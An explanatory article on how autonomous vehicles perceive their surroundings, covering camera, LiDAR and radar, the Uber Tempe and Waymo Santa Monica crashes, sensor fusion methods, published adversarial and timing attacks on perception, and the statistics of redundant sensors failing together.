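# Sensor fusion, temporal consistency checks and adversarial retraining in autonomous vehicles and robots

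## How an autonomous vehicle perceives, and how its perception can be wrong

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus that does some or all of its own driving, using sensors and software in place of a human driver's eyes and judgement. The software usually has four parts, which *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists as perception (working out what is around the vehicle), localization (working out where the vehicle is), planning (choosing what to do next) and control (turning that choice into steering, throttle and braking). Drones and other mobile robots also sense, plan and act, often with fewer sensors.

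An autonomous vehicle can fail to detect a real object (a miss), which can lead it to hit someone, or report an object that is not there (a false detection), which can make it brake hard in front of following traffic. Either can result from ordinary error or from a deliberate attempt to deceive the vehicle.

Engineers have three broad defences. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Temporal consistency checks test whether the current picture is consistent with earlier frames and physically possible motion. Retraining exposes a model to inputs that previously fooled it. How well each defence works depends first on what the sensors measure.

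### What each sensor measures

Most autonomous vehicles use more than one kind of sensing, or modality. A camera records light on a flat grid of pixels. It captures colour and fine texture, so software can read a sign or tell a pedestrian from a post. It does not measure distance, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels, so software has to infer depth from other cues. Darkness also leaves a camera little signal, and low sun can saturate the image.

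Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed crashes in reduced visibility and found some in which FSD did not detect that its cameras were degraded, or warned the driver too late. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's upgraded investigation covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

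LiDAR supplies its own light by emitting laser pulses, and it measures distance by timing their reflections. If a pulse returns after time *t*, the surface lies at distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. Each extra metre of distance adds about 6.7 nanoseconds. The sensor fires pulses at many angles to build a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces around it. Guesmi and Shafique put the range of such systems at over 200 metres, by day or night. A point cloud carries no colour. Fog droplets scatter the pulses, which weakens real returns and can add false ones close to the sensor. A mirror-like surface can deflect a pulse, so that the sensor misses the surface or records a point in the wrong place.

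An automotive radar typically sends a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes the echo with the signal it is still sending. Because the echo left earlier, its frequency is lower, and the difference (the beat frequency) grows with distance. For a stationary target the distance is *R* = *cf*/2*S*, where *c* is the speed of light, *f* is the beat frequency and *S* is the rate at which the chirp rises. Motion adds a Doppler shift, which the radar uses to measure speed directly. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, describes radar as robust in fog and rain but coarse in angle. At a range of 100 metres, a radar that can only separate directions two degrees apart could merge objects less than about 3.5 metres apart side by side, such as a pedestrian and the parked car beside her.

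### One pedestrian, from first echo to brakes

In March 2018, a test SUV run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The SUV carried one roof-mounted LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data, which showed no sensor failure. The reconstruction is an unusually detailed record of how a vehicle processes what its sensors detect.

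Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was travelling at 44 mph, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Less than half a second later, LiDAR detected an unknown object, which the software labelled "other".

The next stage is tracking, in which the software records each object's position, speed and class over time. The design in this case had a serious flaw, because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. The woman's label switched repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, and each time the software in effect treated her as a new object with no history.

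The software predicted an object's path from its past movement and a typical goal for its class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, and that an object classed as "other" would stay still. As its classification of the woman changed, its forecasts alternated between a stationary object and one travelling along the lane next to the SUV. It never predicted that she would cross the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

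The planning software acts on predictions, and for most of the approach it had no prediction that called for action. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed the woman partly in the SUV's lane and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her fully in the SUV's path, and steering around her was no longer possible.

That left the control system, where Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Uber had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that case the design called for an alert and a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

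The SUV was still about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and within Uber's own braking limits it needed roughly 140 feet to stop from 44.8 mph. A correct forecast at that moment would probably have let it stop in time. The NTSB nonetheless identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

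In a more recent case, on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had stepped out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) adds that Waymo later reported minor injuries to NHTSA, which is investigating. If the company's account is right, perception worked, but the car had too little distance left to stop.

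### Broken sensors, odd scenes and attackers

The car in Tempe encountered a scene that its designers had not planned for. Its hardware worked, and nobody tried to deceive it. Perception can also fail because a sensor breaks or because someone interferes on purpose.

One example of a broken sensor is a camera with a damaged image chip, which can corrupt part of the picture or lose the whole frame (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2025, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*). Such faults may be permanent, or they may come and go, as when a loose LiDAR connection fails only at certain temperatures.

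Reflective clothing can cause a vehicle's perception to fail even when no one is trying to deceive it. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of automatic emergency braking by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Safety+Health reports that the researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph toward a dummy crossing a track, under three levels of light, and that two of the three hit it on most runs. Planetizen (2025) identifies the cars that hit dummies wearing reflective strips as a Honda and a Mazda. Later tests by AAA, the US motoring association, suggest that the problem persists as the technology improves. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that avoidance of pedestrians at night rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, but that the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to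 a complete loss of detection.

Khan and colleagues deliberately deceived a detector, PointPillars, by inserting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and adding a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave to a real car in the same scene. The result deserves some caution because the researchers edited recorded data to imitate what an attacker's equipment might produce, and did not build the equipment. They also call PointPillars a fusion model but elsewhere in the paper list it among detectors that use LiDAR alone, so it is unclear how much the false picture contributed.

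A defence that handles one of these cases may do nothing for the others. A monitor that checks for missing frames or dead pixels would catch the damaged chip, but it would miss the reflective jacket, because the camera is working properly, and the phantom pedestrian, because the false data are well formed. Training on more pictures of reflective clothing might fix the error with the jacket but wouldn't help with the damaged chip. A defence aimed at the right problem may also cover only part of it. According to Tesla's analysis, its updated detection of degraded cameras might have affected 3 of the 9 incidents that NHTSA had identified.

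Testing is also less informative about attacks than about random faults and odd scenes. Those occur at some rate, so engineers can use a good sample of them to help predict future failures. An attacker, however, searches for cases the sample left out. A system that handles 99 percent of random faults can still fail every time against someone who has found the remaining 1 percent and can reproduce it.

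### How researchers describe attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Guesmi and Shafique credit Szegedy and colleagues with the discovery, in ordinary 2D images, that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. The usual way to find such a change is to treat it as an optimization problem. The attacker looks for an alteration that minimizes

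*L* = *L*<sub>adv</sub> + *λL*<sub>per</sub>

where *L*<sub>adv</sub> falls as the attacker gets closer to the wrong answer they want, *L*<sub>per</sub> grows with the size of the alteration, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. In an image the alteration changes pixel values; in a point cloud it moves points.

An adversarial patch is a printed adversarial example confined to one area, such as a sticker on a sign, and it can be easy for a person to see. Spoofing instead sends false signals to the sensor. A LiDAR, for instance, may register laser pulses from another source as reflections of its own pulses, and the point cloud then contains surfaces that do not exist.

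A digital attack alters data after a sensor has recorded it. A physical attack alters an object, the light or a signal in the world, and it has to keep working as distance, angle and weather change. An attack's success on digital data is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a road.

Researchers also state what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and internal parameters. A black-box attacker can only observe inputs and outputs, or must build an example against one model and hope it also fools another. A grey-box attacker may know the structure but not the parameters. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks largely target cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar mostly assumes white-box knowledge.

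An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to pass. Older attacks are an easy test for a defence, so high scores against them alone are often weak evidence of how well it will hold up once attackers know about it.

### Why a fooled detector is not yet a crash

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the true ones. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, the area (or volume) two boxes share divided by the total they cover together. A detection counts as correct if this figure and the detector's confidence score both exceed chosen thresholds. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarizes how precision changes as recall rises for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of that figure over all classes.

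mAP is useful for comparing detectors and poor at describing danger. A detector that misses 50 pedestrians in 1,000 has a recall of 95 percent whether those 50 were far down the road or ten metres ahead. Nascimento and colleagues make the same complaint about aggregate metrics in general, which can hide particular failures and their consequences.

The standard measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. A study can report 90 percent for hiding a stop sign from a detector in a single frame or for making a car drive through the junction, which is a very different result. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 25 mph travels about 1.1 metres during one lost frame. It may still respond correctly because the track bridges the gap, another sensor registers the object, or the planner has distance to spare.

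Nascimento and colleagues measured the effects of perception errors in simulation. They skipped the sensors and fed errors directly into the information that perception passes to planning and control, while a simulated vehicle crossed an intersection without traffic lights. Of 18,356 runs, 9,661 contained such errors. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and drift in the angle of reported positions all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Drift in a straight line did not, although it did reduce the distance to the nearest vehicle. These results come from one kind of intersection in one simulator, so the errors' relative effects may differ on other roads.

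The reverse also holds, as Tempe showed: sensors can register a person more than five seconds ahead and the vehicle can still hit her.

### What 48 attack studies cover

Khan and colleagues reviewed research on deliberate attacks in an April 2026 systematization of knowledge, a type of review that sorts a field's results into a common scheme. They found 124 candidate papers by searching academic databases by keyword and following citations in both directions. They removed papers that were off-topic or published outside 2019 to 2025, then read the remaining papers in full. This left 48 peer-reviewed studies, all on road vehicles. They coded each study by features such as the sensor under attack, the attacker's knowledge and the test setting, and sorted the attacks into 20 methods.

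Only 7 of the 48 studies examine attacks on systems that fuse several sensors, and some of those interfere with just one sensor to upset the combined result. The review cites four papers on attacks that deceive several sensors at once. Such coordinated attacks get less study partly because they need precise timing, more equipment and access to fusion software that companies rarely share. Khan and colleagues also blame the common assumption that redundancy makes fusion secure. Sixteen of the studies propose multi-sensor defences, but often don't test whether the fusion they recommend would stop the attack they demonstrated.

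Only 15 of the studies include real-world tests, and fewer cover varied weather and light. Such tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars, which cost more than most university laboratories can afford. Simulators are a limited substitute, because they do not fully reproduce effects such as a laser beam weakening with distance or overloading a camera. An attack that works on recorded data may fail in drizzle, and so may the defence against it. The review also found no study of attacks that degrade perception slowly, over months or years of service.

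*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) identifies a similar gap in knowledge of how attacks affect real vehicle hardware. Its researchers ran different classes of attack on a live platform under a standard 13-second protocol, and recorded how far each one shifted the vehicle's control, how much computation it used and how it affected the system's responsiveness.

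## Combining camera, radar and LiDAR

A planner needs one position for each pedestrian, even when a camera, a radar and a LiDAR have each measured it separately. Sensor fusion produces that single estimate and can happen at different stages of the software. Data-level fusion merges raw measurements. Feature-level fusion merges features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between the raw data and its output. Late fusion, or decision-level fusion, merges the finished detections from separate sensors.

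The boundaries between stages are not sharp. For instance, *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) also uses "data-level" for methods that compute features from one sensor and add them to another's raw input. The stage still matters because it determines how much information is left when the sensors' data are combined, and whether there are separate results to compare if one sensor is wrong.

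### Placing laser points on the image

Data-level fusion of a camera and a LiDAR depends on calibration. Engineers measure how the two sensors are placed and turned relative to each other, which gives a rotation *R* and a shift *t*. They also measure the camera's focal length in pixels, *f*, and the pixel at the centre of its view, (*c*<sub>x</sub>, *c*<sub>y</sub>). For a laser point *p*, the software first computes its position as seen from the camera:

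(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *Rp* + *t*

Here *Z* is the distance straight ahead, and *X* and *Y* are the offsets sideways and vertically. The point then falls on the pixel

*u* = *fX*/*Z* + *c*<sub>x</sub>, *v* = *fY*/*Z* + *c*<sub>y</sub>

Once each laser point is matched to a pixel, the software can give the pixel the point's distance, or give the point the pixel's colour or class. The PointPainting method labels each laser point with the class that an image model assigned to its pixel, then runs an ordinary LiDAR detector on the labelled points.

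Small calibration errors can cause laser points to get the wrong label. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of half a degree moves every point near the image centre by almost 9 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away is 12.5 pixels across, so roughly 70 percent of her laser points would get the background's label.

Projection loses information even when the calibration is perfect. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, point out that two neighbouring pixels can show surfaces that are far apart in space, so projecting the laser points into the image distorts the scene's geometry. Copying camera features onto the laser points instead discards most of the features, because with a typical 32-line LiDAR only about 5 percent of them coincide with a laser point.

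### A shared map from above

BEVFusion avoids this loss by converting the data from both sensors into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground seen from above. One network extracts features from the camera images and another from the LiDAR point cloud. The LiDAR features already have positions in space, so the model only has to flatten them onto the grid.

Camera features are harder to place because a pixel gives a direction but no distance. For each feature, the model estimates the probability of each of 118 distances, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It then puts a copy of the feature at each distance, multiplied by that distance's probability. Six cameras produce about 2 million copies per frame. The model combines all the copies that fall into the same grid cell, which might be 0.4 metres wide.

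The two grids now cover the same patches of ground, and the model stacks them. Further network layers compare neighbouring cells and can correct small misalignments caused by errors in the estimated distance. The last layers estimate each object's centre, size, direction and speed from the merged grid.

The method was too slow to be practical at first because combining the copies took more than half a second. But the cameras don't move relative to the vehicle, so Liu and colleagues worked out in advance which cell each copy belongs to. This and a faster way of adding up the copies cut the step to 12 milliseconds. The whole model handled 8.4 frames a second on a desktop graphics card.

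Liu and colleagues tested BEVFusion on nuScenes, a public set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. In a comparison that used a shortened training run, mAP was 33.3 with cameras alone, 57.6 with LiDAR alone and 66.4 with both. Cameras alone did better than LiDAR alone at marking out crosswalks, lane dividers and other parts of the road surface, and the combination again did best. Rain lowered a LiDAR-only detector's mAP from 62.9 to 59.2, while BEVFusion reached 69.9 in the same rainy scenes.

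The night results are harder to interpret. The LiDAR-only detector's score fell from 62.8 by day to 35.4 at night, although LiDAR supplies its own light. This is likely because the night scenes contain a different mix of objects, so the drop probably doesn't measure the effect of darkness alone.

Other feature-level models use cross-attention in place of a shared grid. The model starts with a list of candidate objects, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, *q* (the query). Every camera or LiDAR feature *i* has a matching list *k<sub>i</sub>* (the key) and some content *v<sub>i</sub>* (the value). The model gives each feature the weight

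*a<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*q*·*k<sub>i</sub>*/√*d*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*q*·*k<sub>j</sub>*/√*d*)

and adds up the contents in those proportions, Σ *a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*. Features that fit the candidate well get most of the weight, and training determines what counts as a good fit. Since a candidate can draw on image features around its expected pixel as well as exactly at it, small calibration errors should matter less than they do in direct projection.

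Both designs can carry a false signal from one sensor into the merged result. Cheng and colleagues tested six fusion models and one camera-only model by placing adversarial patches in the camera's view and leaving the LiDAR data untouched. A patch on an object cut its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. For two of the models, a patch on the background, such as the road, disrupted the detection of objects around it, and mAP fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The laser points still outlined those objects, but a feature-level model produces only one merged result, so there is no separate LiDAR detection to check it against.

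### Matching finished boxes

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the detectors' lists of objects. Cheng and colleagues give Baidu's driving platform, Apollo, as their example.

The software first has to decide which detections belong to the same object. Khan and colleagues describe a common rule in which the software projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the image and measures its overlap with the camera's box as intersection over union. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the software treats the two boxes as one object. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one sits 10 pixels to the side of the other. They share 3,000 pixels out of a combined 5,000, an overlap of 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. At 20 pixels apart, the overlap drops to 0.33, and the software records one object as two.

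When a camera box matches a LiDAR box, the software can take the object's distance from the LiDAR and its class from the camera. Unmatched boxes need another rule, because keeping them all also keeps every sensor's false detections, while dropping them all loses any object that only one sensor detected.

Late fusion makes testing easier because engineers can check or replace one detector without retraining the others, but it loses weak evidence. If the camera and LiDAR detectors each give a distant cyclist a confidence of 0.4 and discard anything below 0.5, neither detection reaches the merging stage. A feature-level model could have combined the two weak signals into a detection. Khan and colleagues also warn that an attacker can defeat late fusion by deceiving several sensors independently, since the merging rule receives only bounding boxes.

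### How much each sensor counts

When two sensors measure the same distance, the software has to decide how far to trust each one. The standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation (the typical size of its error). For a camera reading *x*<sub>c</sub> and a radar reading *x*<sub>r</sub>, the fused distance is

*x* = (*x*<sub>c</sub>/*σ*<sub>c</sub>² + *x*<sub>r</sub>/*σ*<sub>r</sub>²) / (1/*σ*<sub>c</sub>² + 1/*σ*<sub>r</sub>²)

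Suppose the camera measures a pedestrian's distance as 44 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and the radar measures it as 40 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The weights are 1/16 and 1, so the fused distance is (2.75 + 40)/1.0625, or about 40.2 metres. The radar reading has 94 percent of the total weight. The fused standard deviation is 1/√1.0625, or about 0.97 metres, slightly lower than the radar's.

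This weighting gives the lowest possible variance if the two errors are uncorrelated. When the camera has weight *w*, the variance of the combined estimate is *w*²*σ*<sub>c</sub>² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*<sub>r</sub>². This is smallest when *w* = *σ*<sub>r</sub>²/(*σ*<sub>c</sub>² + *σ*<sub>r</sub>²), which is 1/17 here, the same weight that the formula gives the camera.

The same weighting is a weakness if someone spoofs the more trusted sensor. Suppose a false signal makes the radar report 50 metres. The fused distance becomes about 49.6 metres, and the car has almost 10 metres less room to stop than its software calculates. The formula still gives a standard deviation of 0.97 metres, because it depends on the sensors' assumed accuracy, not on whether their readings agree.

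A separate test can compare the readings. It divides the gap between them by the standard deviation to expect for that gap:

*z* = |*x*<sub>c</sub> − *x*<sub>r</sub>| / √(*σ*<sub>c</sub>² + *σ*<sub>r</sub>²)

In this example the denominator is √17, about 4.1 metres. When the radar reads 50 metres, the gap is 6 metres and *z* is 1.5, so a test with a threshold of three standard deviations does not raise an alarm. At 60 metres, *z* is 3.9 and it does. The radar reading can rise to about 56 metres before the test raises an alarm, so an attacker who knows the threshold can move the fused estimate by some 15 metres without being detected by this test.

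A lower threshold would catch more attacks but produce many more false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, genuine readings exceed three standard deviations about once in 370 comparisons. At ten independent comparisons a second, that is one false alarm about every 37 seconds for each object. To catch the 50-metre reading, the threshold would have to be below 1.5, and genuine readings would exceed it in about 15 percent of comparisons. A more accurate camera would help more, because the less precise sensor limits the test, even though the fused estimate depends mostly on the more precise one. With a camera accurate to 1 metre, the same 6-metre gap would be 4.2 standard deviations.

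Learned fusion models weight sensors implicitly through training instead of applying this formula explicitly, which makes it harder to calculate how far one bad sensor could move the result.

### Why fusion needs synchronized clocks

All of this assumes that the measurements describe the same moment. A car approaching a parked van at 25 metres a second covers 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a laser scan that old puts the van 2.5 metres too far away. This error is well within the 12-metre gap that the three-deviation test above tolerates.

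Cameras typically record 30 to 60 frames a second and LiDARs 10 to 20, according to *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025). Each measurement carries a timestamp from its sensor's clock. The fusion software keeps a short queue of measurements from each sensor, pairs those with the closest timestamps, and accepts a pair if the difference is within a set tolerance. A network protocol keeps the clocks aligned, often to less than a millionth of a second.

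The fusion software pairs camera images with laser scans by timestamp alone, without checking whether they show the same scene. The clock protocol has no built-in cryptographic check on who is setting the time. An attacker who has broken into the vehicle's internal network can therefore make the software pair a current image with an old scan. Every measurement is genuine, so a filter for doctored images or point clouds doesn't detect the attack, which Shahriar and colleagues call DejaVu.

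They measured its effect on two detectors, MVXNet and BEVFusion, and a tracker, MMF-JDT, by delaying one or both data streams in recorded drives. The tracker's score starts at 100 and loses points for misses, false detections and switched identities.

| System and score for cars | Delay | No delay | Camera late | LiDAR late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, mAP | 1 frame | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
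| BEVFusion, mAP | 1 frame | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking accuracy | 3 frames | 82.1 | 22.1 | 81.3 | 81.3 |

One late LiDAR frame cut MVXNet's mAP for cars by 88.5 percent, while late camera data made almost no difference. For the tracker, three late camera frames cut accuracy by 73 percent, while late LiDAR data had little effect. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the tracker depends on the texture in camera images to recognize the same car from frame to frame. A vehicle that uses both kinds of model would need both streams to be on time.

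The fall in MVXNet's mAP probably overstates the danger. The recordings came from KITTI, a German driving dataset with about ten LiDAR frames a second. If the recording vehicle is travelling at 10 metres a second, one frame of delay shifts a parked car by a metre. A 4-metre box that is 1 metre out of place has an overlap of 0.6 with the true box, below KITTI's usual threshold of 0.7 for cars. The detection then counts as a failure, although the software still reports a car close to the right place. The score for pedestrians fell less, from 87.6 to 34.2, perhaps partly because KITTI normally applies a looser threshold to them.

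BEVFusion scored 30.5 with late LiDAR data whether the delay was one frame or five. This is surprising because a five-frame delay should displace moving objects much further than a one-frame delay, so the KITTI figures are easier to trust as a measure of how damage grows with delay. The tracker's score can also make a delay look less harmful than it is. It was still 80.9 when both streams were five frames late, but a car relying on those tracks would be responding to the world as it was half a second earlier.

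To see whether these errors could cause a crash, Shahriar and colleagues ran the attack against Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo. In one run, old LiDAR data hid an oncoming truck and the car hit it head-on. In another, the car braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. These runs show that a crash is possible, but they don't give a success rate. The team did not test the attack on a real vehicle, where irregular network delays might make the timing harder to control. An attacker would need access to the internal network and detailed knowledge of it.

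Timing faults can also occur without an attacker. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier work in which small accidental delays degraded fusion. Some of the defences they propose would help against both attacks and accidental delays, such as comparing the timing of the image and LiDAR features, checking the data against the car's own measured motion, and slowing down when the sensor streams don't match. Cryptographically signed timestamps would mainly help against attackers.

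### What developers fit and what they disclose

Waymo has published the most detail about its sensors. Waymo (2024) says its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs, 6 radars and microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Liu and colleagues counted 29 cameras, 5 LiDARs and 6 radars on its earlier vehicles. In a February post announcing driverless operation with the new system, Waymo (2026) attributes the smaller number of cameras partly to a 17-megapixel image sensor. Short-range LiDARs measure the distance to objects in the camera images. Waymo has also redesigned its LiDAR to avoid distorted point clouds near highly reflective signs.

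Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs objects and learned features for later stages. A slide in *ML at Waymo* by Tsui (2026), Waymo's head of machine-learning platform, shows the three sensors feeding this encoder. ServeTheHome (2026), reporting on a talk about Waymo's chips, adds that the encoder receives embeddings, which are lists of learned features. This suggests that the encoder performs feature-level fusion.

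Waymo uses the fusion encoder for split-second reactions and a slower vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to interpret unusual scenes. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov gives an object appearing from behind a parked car as an example of when a split-second reaction is needed.

In its February post, Waymo does not explain how the encoder weighs one sensor against another, how far apart in time two measurements may be, or what happens when the sensors' measurements conflict. It says only that machine-learned models extract "maximum information from each sensor". Outsiders therefore can't repeat the radar calculation above to work out how far one deceived sensor could shift a Waymo car's estimate of a pedestrian's position.

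Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, also uses long-wave infrared, which registers heat and so doesn't depend on daylight or headlights. Scale AI's *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles From the Wheels Up* describes a sensor pod that combines it with cameras, radar and LiDAR. Amazon gives the field of view as 270 degrees from each of the vehicle's four corners. If the vehicle's body blocks a different quarter of the view at each corner, three corners cover any distant object. In its brochure, Zoox (2025) gives a range of over 150 metres and presents the overlap as redundancy. These facts about coverage don't show at what stage the software merges the data or how it handles a conflict between a camera and a radar.

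Tesla's Robotaxi service, like FSD, relies on cameras alone (Fortune, 2025). Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has long argued that other sensors are expensive and unnecessary. Tesla's software can compare overlapping camera views and successive frames, but it cannot check them against distances measured by radar or LiDAR.

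## Redundancy and whether sensors fail independently

Waymo and Zoox use radar and LiDAR as well as cameras, partly in the hope that one sensor will detect what another misses. The argument is that each sensor rarely misses a hazard and different sensors miss hazards for different reasons, so they should almost never all miss the same one. This conclusion depends heavily on the reasons being different, as a short calculation shows.

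### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1 hazard in 1,000. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one sensor does not change the odds of a miss by the other, the chance that both miss the same hazard is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 1 percent of each sensor's misses have a common cause that affects both at once. If *p* is the miss rate and *β* is the share of misses with a common cause, the joint rate is

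*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term is 10 in a million and the second is just under 1 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, 11 times the independent rate. If *β* is 10 percent, the total is about 100 times the independent rate.

Common causes also limit the gains from better hardware. If both sensors' miss rates fall tenfold, the joint miss rate falls a hundredfold when the misses are independent, but only about elevenfold when 1 percent of each sensor's misses have a common cause. Adding a third sensor that shares the common cause lowers the joint rate from 11 to 10 in a million, compared with one in a billion if all three sensors failed independently.

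A common cause of this size is hard to detect in testing. It corresponds to a correlation of only 0.01 between the two sensors' misses. A test fleet that passed 100,000 hazards would record about one joint miss on average, and none about a third of the time.

Two sensors can also fail together when no single event disables both. Suppose 1 percent of hazards are hard for every sensor to detect, perhaps because they are small or half hidden. Each sensor misses 5 percent of the hard hazards and 0.05 percent of the rest, which still averages about 1 in 1,000. Even if the sensors' misses are independent within each group, both sensors miss about 25 hazards in a million, and most of those are hard ones.

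### Mobileye's two separate channels

Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, bases its design on the independence argument. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts ordinary sensor fusion, in which all the sensors contribute to one model of the surroundings, with two channels that each build a complete model. One channel uses only cameras and the other uses only radar and LiDAR. Mobileye ran a separate fleet of development cars for each channel to make sure either could drive alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the design to carrying two smartphones with different operating systems, which are unlikely to crash at the same time.

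Mobileye's safety methodology describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' separate probabilities of missing it. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, this would reduce the data needed for testing to tens of thousands of hours per channel, compared with hundreds of millions of hours for a system that fuses its sensors before building a model of the surroundings.

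These figures fit a standard statistical rule. If a system runs for *T* hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that it fails, on average, less than about three times per *T* hours. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, and showing a rate below one in 100 million hours takes about 300 million.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written for Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, set a goal of 10 million hours between sensing failures that could lead to a crash. For comparison, Weast put human drivers at about 50,000 hours between injury crashes. He calculated that two independent subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times the goal. A fleet of 100 cars could test one subsystem to the 10,000-hour standard in a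 few months.

The calculation in effect counts two failures as simultaneous if they fall in the same hour. Most detection errors last far less than an hour, so the estimate is cautious for them. Mud on a lens, one of Weast's examples, could last much longer. If failures in both subsystems lasted ten hours and nobody noticed, they would overlap about once in 5 million hours, which misses the goal.

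A common cause would have a larger effect. If 1 percent of failures affected both subsystems, joint failures would occur about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the goal allows. Meeting the goal would require common causes to account for less than about 0.1 percent of failures.

To show that the share is this low, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 failures of one subsystem with no simultaneous failure of the other, by the same statistical rule. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving, as long as testing the whole system directly against the 10-million-hour goal. Testing the subsystems separately therefore saves driving only if engineers have other evidence that they fail independently. Engineers could expose both subsystems to the same fog or glare on a test track, or count minor errors, which are more frequent but may overlap more or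 less often than serious ones. Mobileye's pages on the method don't report how often the two subsystems have failed together.

Separate channels have advantages even if their failures are somewhat correlated. A car whose camera channel fails can keep driving on radar and LiDAR. Two complete models can also be compared when one is wrong, whereas a feature-level model produces only a single merged result.

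Mobileye has since qualified its reliance on average failure rates. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a long average time between failures is critical but not sufficient, and that a developer must also eliminate "unreasonable risk". This matters for common-cause failures, which can be rare on average and still occur every time a particular condition arises.

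### What the sensors share

How often a sensor fails depends on what counts as a failure. Weast asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed, and answers that only errors that could lead to a crash should count. That definition is sensible for safety, but it makes the failure rate depend on the planner and the traffic as well as the sensor, so a frame-by-frame miss rate can't be used directly in the calculation above.

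The claim that sensors fail for different reasons has good support in physics. Darkness, for example, hampers a camera but not a LiDAR. But some conditions cause errors in more than one type of sensor. In fog, a camera and a LiDAR can both miss the same pedestrian, though the LiDAR more typically reports false points. The parked SUV in Santa Monica blocked the view of the child for both cameras and LiDAR, and adding more sensors to the same car would not have restored it.

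Reflective material may be another shared cause of sensor failure, given the IIHS braking tests and Waymo's redesign of its LiDAR. Neither case shows two modalities failing at once, but both are reasons to test reflective surfaces against all modalities together.

Redundant systems within a vehicle also share parts other than the sensors. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on combining several complete driving systems in one vehicle, notes that these systems may share sensors, low-level controllers and actuators. The clocks that Shahriar and colleagues attacked are also shared. Two neural networks trained on the same drives may both fail on an object missing from those drives.

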